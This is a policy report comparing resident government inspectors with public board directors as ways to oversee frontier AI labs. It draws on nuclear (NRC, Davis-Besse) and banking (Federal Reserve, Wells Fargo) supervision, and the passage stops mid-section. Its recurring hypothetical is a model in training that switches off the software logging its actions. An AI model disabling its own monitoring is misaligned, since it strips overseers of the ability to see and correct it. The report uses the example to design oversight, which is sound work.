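# Resident Regulatory Inspectors or Government Board Seats: Two Ways for the Public to Oversee AI Labs

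## What are the two arrangements, and who proposes them for AI labs?

Governments have two established ways of overseeing a company from the inside. They can station officials at the company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants and large banks, or place people on its board of directors, usually where the state owns shares. Researchers and politicians have proposed versions of both for frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models.

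The proposals concern safety decisions, which are choices about whether and how to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model given its risks. Suppose a lab is two months into training a new model when its safety team finds that an intermediate version, in a simulated task, switches off the software that records its actions. Stopping the run would set the lab back weeks and cost a great deal of money. Management could stop, continue with tighter monitoring, or decide that the test was poor and carry on.

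A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who regularly works at the regulated site. At this lab, the inspector could attend the meeting where the safety team presents the result, ask for the raw logs and talk to the engineer who ran the test. If the explanations were weak, the inspector would call the agency, which could order a pause if the law gave it that power. A public director is a voting board member whom a public authority names to represent the public interest. The director holds a more senior position than the inspector but would hear of the result only if management brought it to the board or the director had thought to ask. The director could then argue and vote for a pause, but on a board of nine would need four more votes to pass it.

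Like a government director, a board observer may attend meetings and receive papers, but an observer has no vote. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2026 to admit private embedded evaluators. Like resident inspectors, these evaluators work inside a lab, but they do so under an agreement with it and without a regulator's legal powers.

### What a board does and what a regulator does

Stockholders usually elect a company's board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large transactions, and limits the risks managers may take, but leaves daily work to them. It decides by majority vote, so a single director cannot give orders alone. Each director also has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the corporation and its stockholders. This duty limits how far a government's nominee may serve the government.

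Some boards have more direct power over safety. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company, and its safety-and-security committee can halt a new model's release, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. A public director on a committee like that would have much more influence than one vote in nine would give.

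A regulator is outside the company and gets its powers from a statute. It sets rules, grants or withdraws licences, investigates and penalises. Many regulators work mainly from reports and occasional inspections. Supervision is a more intensive form of regulation, in which officials may continuously gather information from inside a firm and have discretion to act on it. Resident inspectors do this at nuclear plants, and bank examiners do it by reviewing a bank's records, staff and risk controls. Each of the largest banks has its own team of examiners.

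| | Resident inspector | Public director |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The regulator, from its own staff | A public authority, under a statute or by voting public shares |
| Who pays | The regulator, often out of fees on the industry | Usually the company, as with its other directors |
| What they may see | Whatever the statute opens: documents, meetings, staff at every level | Board papers, and company records on request |
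| Whom they may tell | Superiors at the agency, under confidentiality rules | Fellow directors; reporting to government needs a legal basis |
| What they may order | Little alone; the agency may order changes or a delay | Nothing alone; a board majority may direct management |

These are the usual forms, but a legislature could change any feature in the table. For example, it could pay public directors from the Treasury or let an inspector halt a training run immediately.

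This report compares the roles on three tests. *Information* is what the overseer learns about a safety decision, how early, and how much of it the company has selected beforehand. *Leverage* is the ability to change, delay or stop the decision. *Resistance to capture* is how well the overseer avoids regulatory capture, a drift over time towards serving the firm it oversees. Capture can be material, through money and careers, or cultural, through a shared outlook. A related danger is co-optation, in which the company draws the overseer into a decision so that the overseer shares responsibility for it and lends it legitimacy. The tests can conflict, because the daily contact that gives an inspector good information can also lead the inspector to see things the company's way.

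### The case for supervisors

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee labs much as they oversee banks. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could request more information when something worried them, observe internal meetings and interview employees at all levels. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

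Wills combines information powers with discretion because AI changes quickly and many of its most serious risks are still speculative. A rigid rulebook could soon be out of date. A supervisor can start with informal guidance and escalate if needed, and a company has some reason to be candid if candour leads to more lenient supervision. Supervisors would also learn about a lab's unannounced capabilities and how it uses its own models. In the training run described above, no release is near, so an overseer who looked only at releases would have nothing to examine.

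Wills concedes that supervision has risks. Supervisors can use their discretion arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, and an overzealous supervisor could hold back useful products. The prospect of better-paid jobs in industry may make officials deferential. The agency's mandate may spread to matters that other regulators handle better, and its access to labs' secrets makes it a target for hackers. Wills thinks good design and hiring can manage these risks. His argument relies on the record of supervision in fields such as banking, aviation and nuclear power, where measures of risk are more settled than in AI. The comparison therefore supports the method more than it supports confidence about the results.

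Supervision does not strictly require an office at the lab, and some of its advocates regard physical residence as a practical detail. They care more that the attention is continuous and dedicated, because a danger can arise between scheduled reviews, particularly when a lab uses an unreleased model for its own research, and because people who follow one company for years learn its systems and habits and know whom to ask. Nuclear inspectors need to be on site because much of the evidence at a plant is physical. Bank examiners work mostly from documents and data that they can read elsewhere, and AI looks closer to banking. One exception is close study of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because examining them on the lab's premises avoids making another copy that someone could steal. This kind of attention is expensive, and governments could afford it mainly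 because so few companies work at the frontier.

### Public stock and public directors

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has set out the most detailed route to public directors. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would make large AI companies pay a tax in newly issued stock until the government held half of all their shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage. The rule would apply to each class of stock, including any class with extra votes, and later share issues would trigger matching transfers. The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, which includes many firms besides the frontier AI labs. Sanders's office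 based the figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* on current valuations.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the stock. The president would nominate its members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed, and these representatives would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would deal directly with the problem of fiduciary duty by making these goals a proper purpose for a director, even where they conflict with the company's financial interests, and by protecting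 the representatives from liability for pursuing them.

The number of seats is less certain than the campaign for the bill implies. The op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, promises equal representation on every board. The bill itself ties the number of seats to the rights that the shares carry. It overrides company charters on issuing stock and on directors' duties, but not on who elects the board. At OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the directors, half the stock might therefore bring less than half the seats. Half the votes would let the Commission block any stockholder resolution that needs a majority, but stockholders do not normally vote on training runs, so the Commission's influence over a decision like the one above would depend on its board seats.

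The bill has other drafting problems. Commissioners may not have worked for an AI company in the two years before appointment and may not join one for five years afterwards, but the bill sets no such limits for the representatives who would sit on the boards. One clause bars anyone on an AI company's board from serving as a commissioner, while another requires reports on commissioners who sit on such boards. The Commission would publish its stockholder votes every quarter, but its annual report on boardroom positions could leave out material non-public information, which would probably include a troubling test result from the middle of a training run.

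Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee in mid-August. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) goes further than the bill on control, calling for "Democratic Board Control" of frontier labs, with half the board's seats plus one.

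Critics object to government ownership. The American Action Forum's *AI* warns that government directors at rival firms would all represent the same shareholder and would have reason to manage the whole industry instead of making each firm compete. The Sanders bill forbids the Commission to coordinate the conduct of competitors. That clause answers part of the worry, but it might also prevent the Commission from slowing several labs at once for safety. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects that a government that owns part of the AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

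OpenAI's own offer is far smaller. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Other American AI companies would give similar stakes, and a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth, would hold them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would likely need an act of Congress.

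Ziady, Avcioglu and Axios mention no board seat. The Next Web (2026) reports that it is still unclear what voting rights the new shares would carry and how they would fit with the Foundation, which owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, a 5% holder could seldom elect a director alone. As reported, the offer shares profits and adds little or no oversight. It could even weaken existing oversight because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

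### Testing and standards bodies

The heads of two AI labs have proposed arrangements that need neither a resident inspector nor a public director. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He would require a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation under government inspection. The government could block a deployment that posed unacceptable risks.

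Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan on July 14, 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Labs would submit models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States.

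Both plans focus mainly on the release of a finished model, and neither clearly covers the decision to continue the training run. Nguyen and colleagues see a related weakness in the Hassabis plan, which does not say whether access to models is guaranteed or up to each lab. They recommend tying industry funding to access that includes internal, undeployed systems, and certifying continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. A standards body with those powers would come fairly close to the supervision Wills describes.

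### Federal law in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier AI lab to admit a resident inspector or put a public director on its board. President Trump's executive order of June 2 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a survey published by the law firm Crowell & Moring on November 18, 2026, describes compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers as a subject of pending bills. Some states have gone further, and Amodei notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency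 laws.

Officials have still affected releases. Avcioglu reports that in June Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and restored it after addressing policymakers' safety concerns. Ziady reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners with government approval. In both cases the government had leverage over the availability of models, though not their training, without having anyone inside the company.

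Several bills would make review compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in the Senate that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The House's FRONTIER Act would also displace state rules on audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called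 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Sanders bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

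## How do resident inspectors at nuclear plants work, and what have they caught and missed?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors in the United States, runs the best-known resident inspector programme. Before it began, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the programme. A trial that started in June 1974 placed two inspectors where they could together cover four reactor sites. The NRC adopted the arrangement in 1977 and assigned twenty inspectors to plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

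The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 slowed the programme at first, then sped it up. At the end of September 1979 the NRC had 40 inspectors on site against a goal of 49, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. It planned to have 157 a year later, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC counts about 150 in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They take allegations from employees and make the agency's first assessment when something goes wrong. The public can read their assessments in quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

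Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from socializing with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. They may stay at one plant for at most seven years. The limit used to be five, and when the NRC (1997) moved to extend it, its staff were trying to balance objectivity against experience.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, gives inspectors their access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) requires a plant's owner to open its records, premises and activities to inspection and to provide rent-free office space for the inspectors' exclusive use. Once inspectors have identified themselves and met the controls on security, radiation and personal safety, they must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". In guidance on the rule, NRC staff accepted minor delays for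 safety and security reasons. Employees and contractors may not warn others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. Inspectors therefore have far more access than a visitor or a board member would normally get.

### How a finding becomes an order

Suppose a resident sees a rust-coloured stain under a valve on a backup cooling pump during a walk-down (a tour of part of the plant to check its equipment). The resident looks up the valve in the corrective-action records, where employees log faults and how they fixed them. Three entries in two years describe the same stain, and each time a crew cleaned it up and closed the entry.

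The resident then asks the operators whether the pump would work in an emergency. They need to answer quickly, because the plant's licence limits how long a safety system may be out of service before the operators must shut down the reactor. An inspector's question can therefore lead to a shutdown within hours or days without any order from the NRC.

The NRC then assesses how much the fault mattered. If it was minor, the company must still correct it, but the inspectors need not document a finding. Otherwise the NRC gives the finding a colour. For reactor equipment, it usually bases the colour on a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many equipment failures and human errors to estimate how likely the reactor core is to be damaged. Green means the fault added less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. White means it added between one in a million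 and one in 100,000, yellow between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and red more than that. The NRC uses decision rules to give the same colours to findings about security or emergency planning, because the calculation does not fit them.

The colours feed into an action matrix, which sets the NRC's response to a plant's overall record. Performance indicators that the company reports, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns, count as well. In simplified form the matrix looks like this:

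| The plant's record | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Everything green | The baseline inspections that every plant gets |
| One or two white results | An extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| Three white results or one yellow in the same safety area | A broader inspection and meetings with senior managers |
| One red result, several yellow, or serious problems that persist | A large team inspection and possibly an order |
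| Unacceptable performance | An order to change, suspend or revoke the licence; the plant may not run |

Residents decide where to look, what to ask and when to call the regional office, but they cannot operate equipment or order a shutdown. They and their regional supervisors can settle a green finding. For anything higher, risk analysts and managers from the region and headquarters propose a colour, which the company can contest before the NRC makes it final. Senior officials issue orders, while the five commissioners set the rules and decide the largest questions. Resolving a contested rating can take months, so the matrix is more useful for correcting a neglected plant than for stopping a sudden danger. The NRC relies on licence limits and its power to issue an immediate order to stop a sudden danger.

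Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, shows what this process can catch. NRC inspectors found that its plan for an extreme flood, which relied on stacking sandbags on top of steel floodgates, would not have protected vital equipment. The company disputed the finding, but the NRC rated it yellow in October 2010 and the company improved its defences. The following summer the river flooded the land around the plant, which had already shut down for refuelling. The water stayed below the most extreme level in the plan, so it did not fully test the original weakness, but it showed that the hazard was real. Residents routinely inspect flood protection, and anyone who compared the written procedure with the physical evidence could have seen the problem.

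### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, during a refuelling outage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, its operator FirstEnergy found a deep cavity in the reactor vessel head, the heavy steel lid that helps hold in the hot, pressurised cooling water. The water, which contains boric acid to help control the reactor, had leaked through cracks in the tubes that control rods pass through. As the water evaporated, it left behind acid that ate through about 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel lining at that spot, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor. The NRC later called the incident one of the most serious nuclear safety events in U.S. history.

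There had been warning signs for years. In 1999, workers had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits off the air coolers inside the containment building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. FirstEnergy thought the deposits' reddish-brown colour came from the coolers themselves. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company later acknowledged its staff had recognised the individual problems but saw "no collective significance" in them.

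During the refuelling outage in April 2000, nearly two years before the discovery, a resident inspector also saw the evidence, in a photograph of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of Congress, reproduced the photograph in its report on the case. The inspector had access to the evidence but did not recognise that rust on a thick steel lid needed an explanation before the reactor started again.

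Part of the reason was that the industry and the NRC both thought this kind of damage was unlikely. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that someone would notice leaking nozzles before they seriously damaged the head. Notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the company treated acid on the head as a "routine" condition report and left a 1996 report on it open for about two years. The employee responsible for boric acid control also had many other duties. A resident who relied on the company's classification would have had little reason to call the region.

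An NRC task force set up after the discovery concluded that the event could have been prevented. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the task force's findings that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants, that the owner had failed to make sure safety problems got proper attention, and that the NRC had failed to bring together information it already had. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

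The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, separately examined the April 2000 outage. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, noted that the agency's reply called its work during that outage an "institutional failure". That description is fair if it means that the fault went beyond one resident. The resident had the photograph, other people had the history of nozzle cracks, and the NRC had no reliable way to combine the two.

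The NRC also failed to force a prompt shutdown, though the residents had little part in that decision. By late 2001, cracked nozzles at other plants had led NRC staff to suspect the same problem at Davis-Besse, and they prepared an order to shut the reactor down for inspection. FirstEnergy resisted, saying the reactor could run safely until the end of March 2002, and the NRC dropped the order and agreed to a compromise date of February 16, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. In December 2002, the Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they were concerned about the financial effect on the operator, ENR reported.

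The commissioners rejected that conclusion. Meserve (2003), replying as chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, wrote that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly right and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Whether money influenced the staff remains disputed. Either way, the agency had the power to shut down the reactor and strongly suspected a problem with the nozzles. It negotiated a later shutdown date while a hole it did not know about was growing in the reactor's lid.

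### What the inspection record leaves out

Davis-Besse had a problem for years before the NRC recorded one, which makes it hard to judge inspectors by what they write down. If inspectors record ten violations in a hundred visits, the plant may have broken the rules ten times and been caught each time. It may also have broken them twenty times under inspectors who notice half of all violations. The recorded rate is the chance that a violation exists multiplied by the chance that the inspector detects it:

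recorded rate = violation rate × detection rate

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used NRC inspection records from commercial reactors to try to separate how often violations occur from how often inspectors detect them. He jointly estimated the chance of a violation, based on features of the plant, and the chance of detection, based on features of the inspection, including who carried it out. If one inspector repeatedly recorded more violations than colleagues did at comparable plants, Feinstein could attribute part of the difference to detection. He found that inspectors varied considerably in how much they detected and that a substantial number of violations probably went unrecorded.

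His estimates depend on the model, which will attribute differences between plants to the inspectors if the NRC sends its toughest inspectors to its worst plants and the data do not fully measure how bad those plants are. The data also come from the programme's early years, before the NRC introduced its present colour-coded system in 2000, and they cover inspectors in general, not only residents. Still, the NRC has seen similar inconsistency since then. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the NRC's regions differed in how many green findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. The agency responded with guidance and training on what counts as more than minor. So the second inspector at each site does more than help with the workload, since two people are less likely than one to overlook a problem.

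### Cuts to inspection since 2025

The NRC is now reducing its inspections substantially. The ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law, directed the agency to make oversight more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to cut "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor oversight and security rules. That July, the NRC began instructing inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of aiming for the average.

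On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved the larger changes that King had proposed. Before these changes, a typical site with two reactors received 2,012 hours of baseline inspection a year. Together with the earlier changes and a separate overhaul of security inspections, the new programme cuts hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That would leave about 1,250 hours. Security inspection falls by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028 the companies will also lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

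Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, who will take on some work from regional specialists. Staff had proposed ending the separate team inspection of how well each company finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but it will take place every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Engineering team inspections will also move from every year to every three years.

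King defends the cuts by arguing that plants have become safer. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. Since 2015, there have been about 70% fewer findings above green per year, on average, than in the period before. The first two figures are more persuasive because they depend much less on how hard inspectors look. Findings could have fallen partly because inspectors miss more problems, which was Feinstein's concern, although King attributes much of the fall to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous.

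Commissioner Matthew Marzano voted for the changes with reservations. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) argues that an engineering inspection should not be judged by how serious its findings are, because its purpose is to show how close equipment is to failing. He also worries that the cuts will overextend residents and make the NRC rely more on companies to find their own faults, so that it could miss the early signs of a declining safety culture. Some details of the revised programme support his concerns. It spends fewer hours on boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse, and ends the separate flood-protection procedure, moving its checks into other inspections. Each change may be reasonable at plants with good records, but a procedure that seldom finds anything can still be worth keeping if the rare fault it catches is severe.

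The NRC has also lost some of its independence. The White House Office of Management and Budget can now review reactor safety rules that the agency used to adopt on its own, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (POWER, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14300 sets an 18-month deadline for licensing decisions on new reactors, enforced by limiting the fees the NRC can recover. The agency is putting licensing and inspection under the same managers, and the commissioners have told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as resources move away from oversight.

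Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that the orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where court rulings after the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government and the plant's operator. The NRC's spokesman did not comment on independence but said the inspection cuts were based on extensive evidence. No one has shown that a resident has overlooked a fault because of the new orders. The larger worry is how officials will respond when a resident reports a fault, since they now face deadlines and White House review that their predecessors did not.

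Resident inspectors also have fewer colleagues to consult. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that many of those who left were senior specialists. Residents need specialists' advice when they see something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of corrosion.

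### What would carry over to an AI lab

An inspector walking through a nuclear plant can see a stain on the floor even if no employee reports it, but software leaves evidence only where someone has arranged to record it. Walking around the lab would not reveal what happened in the training run described earlier, where a model switched off the software that logged its actions. To do the equivalent of a walk-down, an inspector would have to search the raw logs and rerun the test, which requires accounts on the lab's systems and enough computing power. Even the NRC will now inspect remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

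The colours would be harder to copy. They rely on decades of data about pumps and valves, a common definition of the accident to avoid, and calculations that both sides broadly accept. Nobody can say how much one failed test raises the yearly chance that an AI model escapes its developer's control. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, including nuclear power, and found that they worked less well when any of four elements was weak: institutional capacity, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. An AI inspectorate could have good access but lack clear requirements, and its ratings would then rest on judgement, as the NRC's did before 2000. According to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, critics called that earlier system inconsistent and overly subjective.

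The access rule would carry over more easily. A law could give inspectors the same access to internal systems as a lab's own safety staff, forbid the lab from warning teams that an inspector is looking at their work, and let employees report concerns in private. The trackers where engineers log bugs and incidents closely resemble corrective-action records. An inspector who could search them might find that three teams had seen a model disable its monitoring and that each had closed the report as a problem with the test. Davis-Besse suggests that the inspector should be free to question that explanation and should have agency specialists who see similar reports from other labs.

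A lab could also work under something like the time limits in a reactor's licence. If monitoring failed during a training run, the developer might have 24 hours to restore it or pause the run. Regulators and developers could agree on that rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, and the inspector would only have to determine when the monitoring stopped.

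## How do examiners assigned to large banks work, and does their attention reduce risk?

Two federal agencies send teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding company, the parent company that owns the bank and its sister businesses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter, including the main banks inside most of the largest groups. A company like Wells Fargo therefore deals with both. The Federal Reserve relies as far as it can on the OCC's examination reports about the bank, and the two staffs meet regularly to share plans and findings.

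### A team at one of the largest banks

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2014. The New York Fed is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, which supervise companies under authority from the Board of Governors in Washington. Each of the largest companies had its own team of eight to 21 people, averaging 12. On average, another nine specialists in areas such as credit, trading or computer models worked with each team.

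A senior officer led the team and dealt with the company's chief executive and directors. Financial analysts followed the company's earnings, capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash it could raise quickly). Other team members each followed a line of business or a function such as executive pay. If six AI labs each had a team this size, the government would need about 125 people, not counting headquarters staff.

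The team could ask for any report the company produced and had access to its internal reporting systems. Reports arrived daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Examiners were especially interested in the papers that went to senior managers and the board, because these showed what decision-makers knew. They also asked several employees the same question, since inconsistent answers could point to a problem. After a big decision they might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" There was far too much material to read closely, so they mostly looked for changes.

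When something worried examiners, they could hold extra meetings, request special data and test a few transactions, or they could open a formal examination, with a letter to the bank, a written scope, a closing meeting and a report. Teams often preferred the less formal method because it was quicker. About half of their work compared several companies, for instance by asking each one how it would survive a severe recession. The NRC lacked a reliable way to make such comparisons before Davis-Besse.

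The work followed an annual cycle. The senior officer first identified the company's main risks and drafted a plan, which the company never saw. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve set the final priorities and revisited them twice a year. The team proposed ratings at the end of the cycle, and the committee compared them with similar companies' ratings before approving them.

The share of their hours that examiners spent in offices at the bank fell from roughly 90% in the previous decade to about 55% in 2014, as the New York Fed moved teams back to its own building. Remote access had made the bank's offices less necessary, and managers hoped the move would help examiners share information and stay independent.

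### From a question to a growth limit

Examiners can press a bank to change in several ways. In rough order of force, the main ones are:

| Instrument | What it does | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Question or informal observation | Prompts an explanation or a voluntary fix | No |
| Matter requiring attention | Tells the bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Tells the bank to start fixing a serious or repeated problem at once | No |
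| Rating | Can limit mergers and new branches if it is poor | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Commits the bank to fix several weaknesses, often under restrictions | No |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Binds the bank legally, with fines if it fails to comply | Usually |
| Removal of an officer or director | Ends that person's role and can bar them from banking | Usually |
| Growth limit | Stops the bank expanding until it meets set conditions | Usually |

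Supervisors can start further down the table. A team can issue the milder findings largely by itself, but stronger measures need approval from more senior officials. Removing someone is hard because the agency must show that the person committed serious misconduct, and poor judgement is usually not enough.

Supervisors mostly ask banks to fix problems and rarely take formal action. Eisenbach and colleagues report that between January 2011 and November 2014, supervisors issued about 1,340 matters requiring attention and 160 requiring immediate attention to the largest companies in the New York district. They took about 20 formal actions in that period, or one for every 75 findings. Banks may have fixed most problems when asked, or supervisors may have been reluctant to go further. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation is right because the findings are confidential.

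The matters requiring attention that supervisors had closed by the end of the period had stayed open for 1.4 years on average. An AI lab might release several models in that time, so the same routine would need much shorter deadlines there.

### The limit on Wells Fargo

After Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve used one of its strongest measures, barring the company from growing until the company improved its governance and controls (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, February 2, 2018). Wells Fargo was also to replace four directors that year. It agreed to help investigators decide whether to act against individuals, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*.

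The limit held Wells Fargo's assets to $1.95 trillion (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called it an "unprecedented punishment". The bank could still make loans and take deposits, but it could not grow as its rivals could. To have the limit lifted, it had to improve its governance and risk management and have a third party review the changes. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on June 3, 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025).

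Much of the growth limit's force came from putting the burden of proof on the bank. Examiners who issue an ordinary finding have to keep showing that the problem is serious enough to justify stronger action, but under the limit the bank had to show that it had fixed the problem, and each year of delay cost its stockholders more. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the result to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Barr had been in charge of supervision for part of that time, and no comparable bank without a limit exists to test his account. The limit also came after customers had been harmed, so the case is better evidence of supervisors' leverage over a bank than of their ability to detect problems early.

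A regulator could do something similar to a lab by limiting its computing power or its number of customers until its safety controls improved. That might work on a lab with persistently weak controls, but it would be too slow to settle whether a lab should continue a training run next week.

### Two natural experiments

It is hard to measure whether supervision makes banks safer, because examiners spend more time on banks that worry them. In a simple comparison, heavily supervised banks would look riskier even if examiners were reducing their risk. Economists therefore look for cases in which a bank gets more or less attention for reasons unrelated to its risk.

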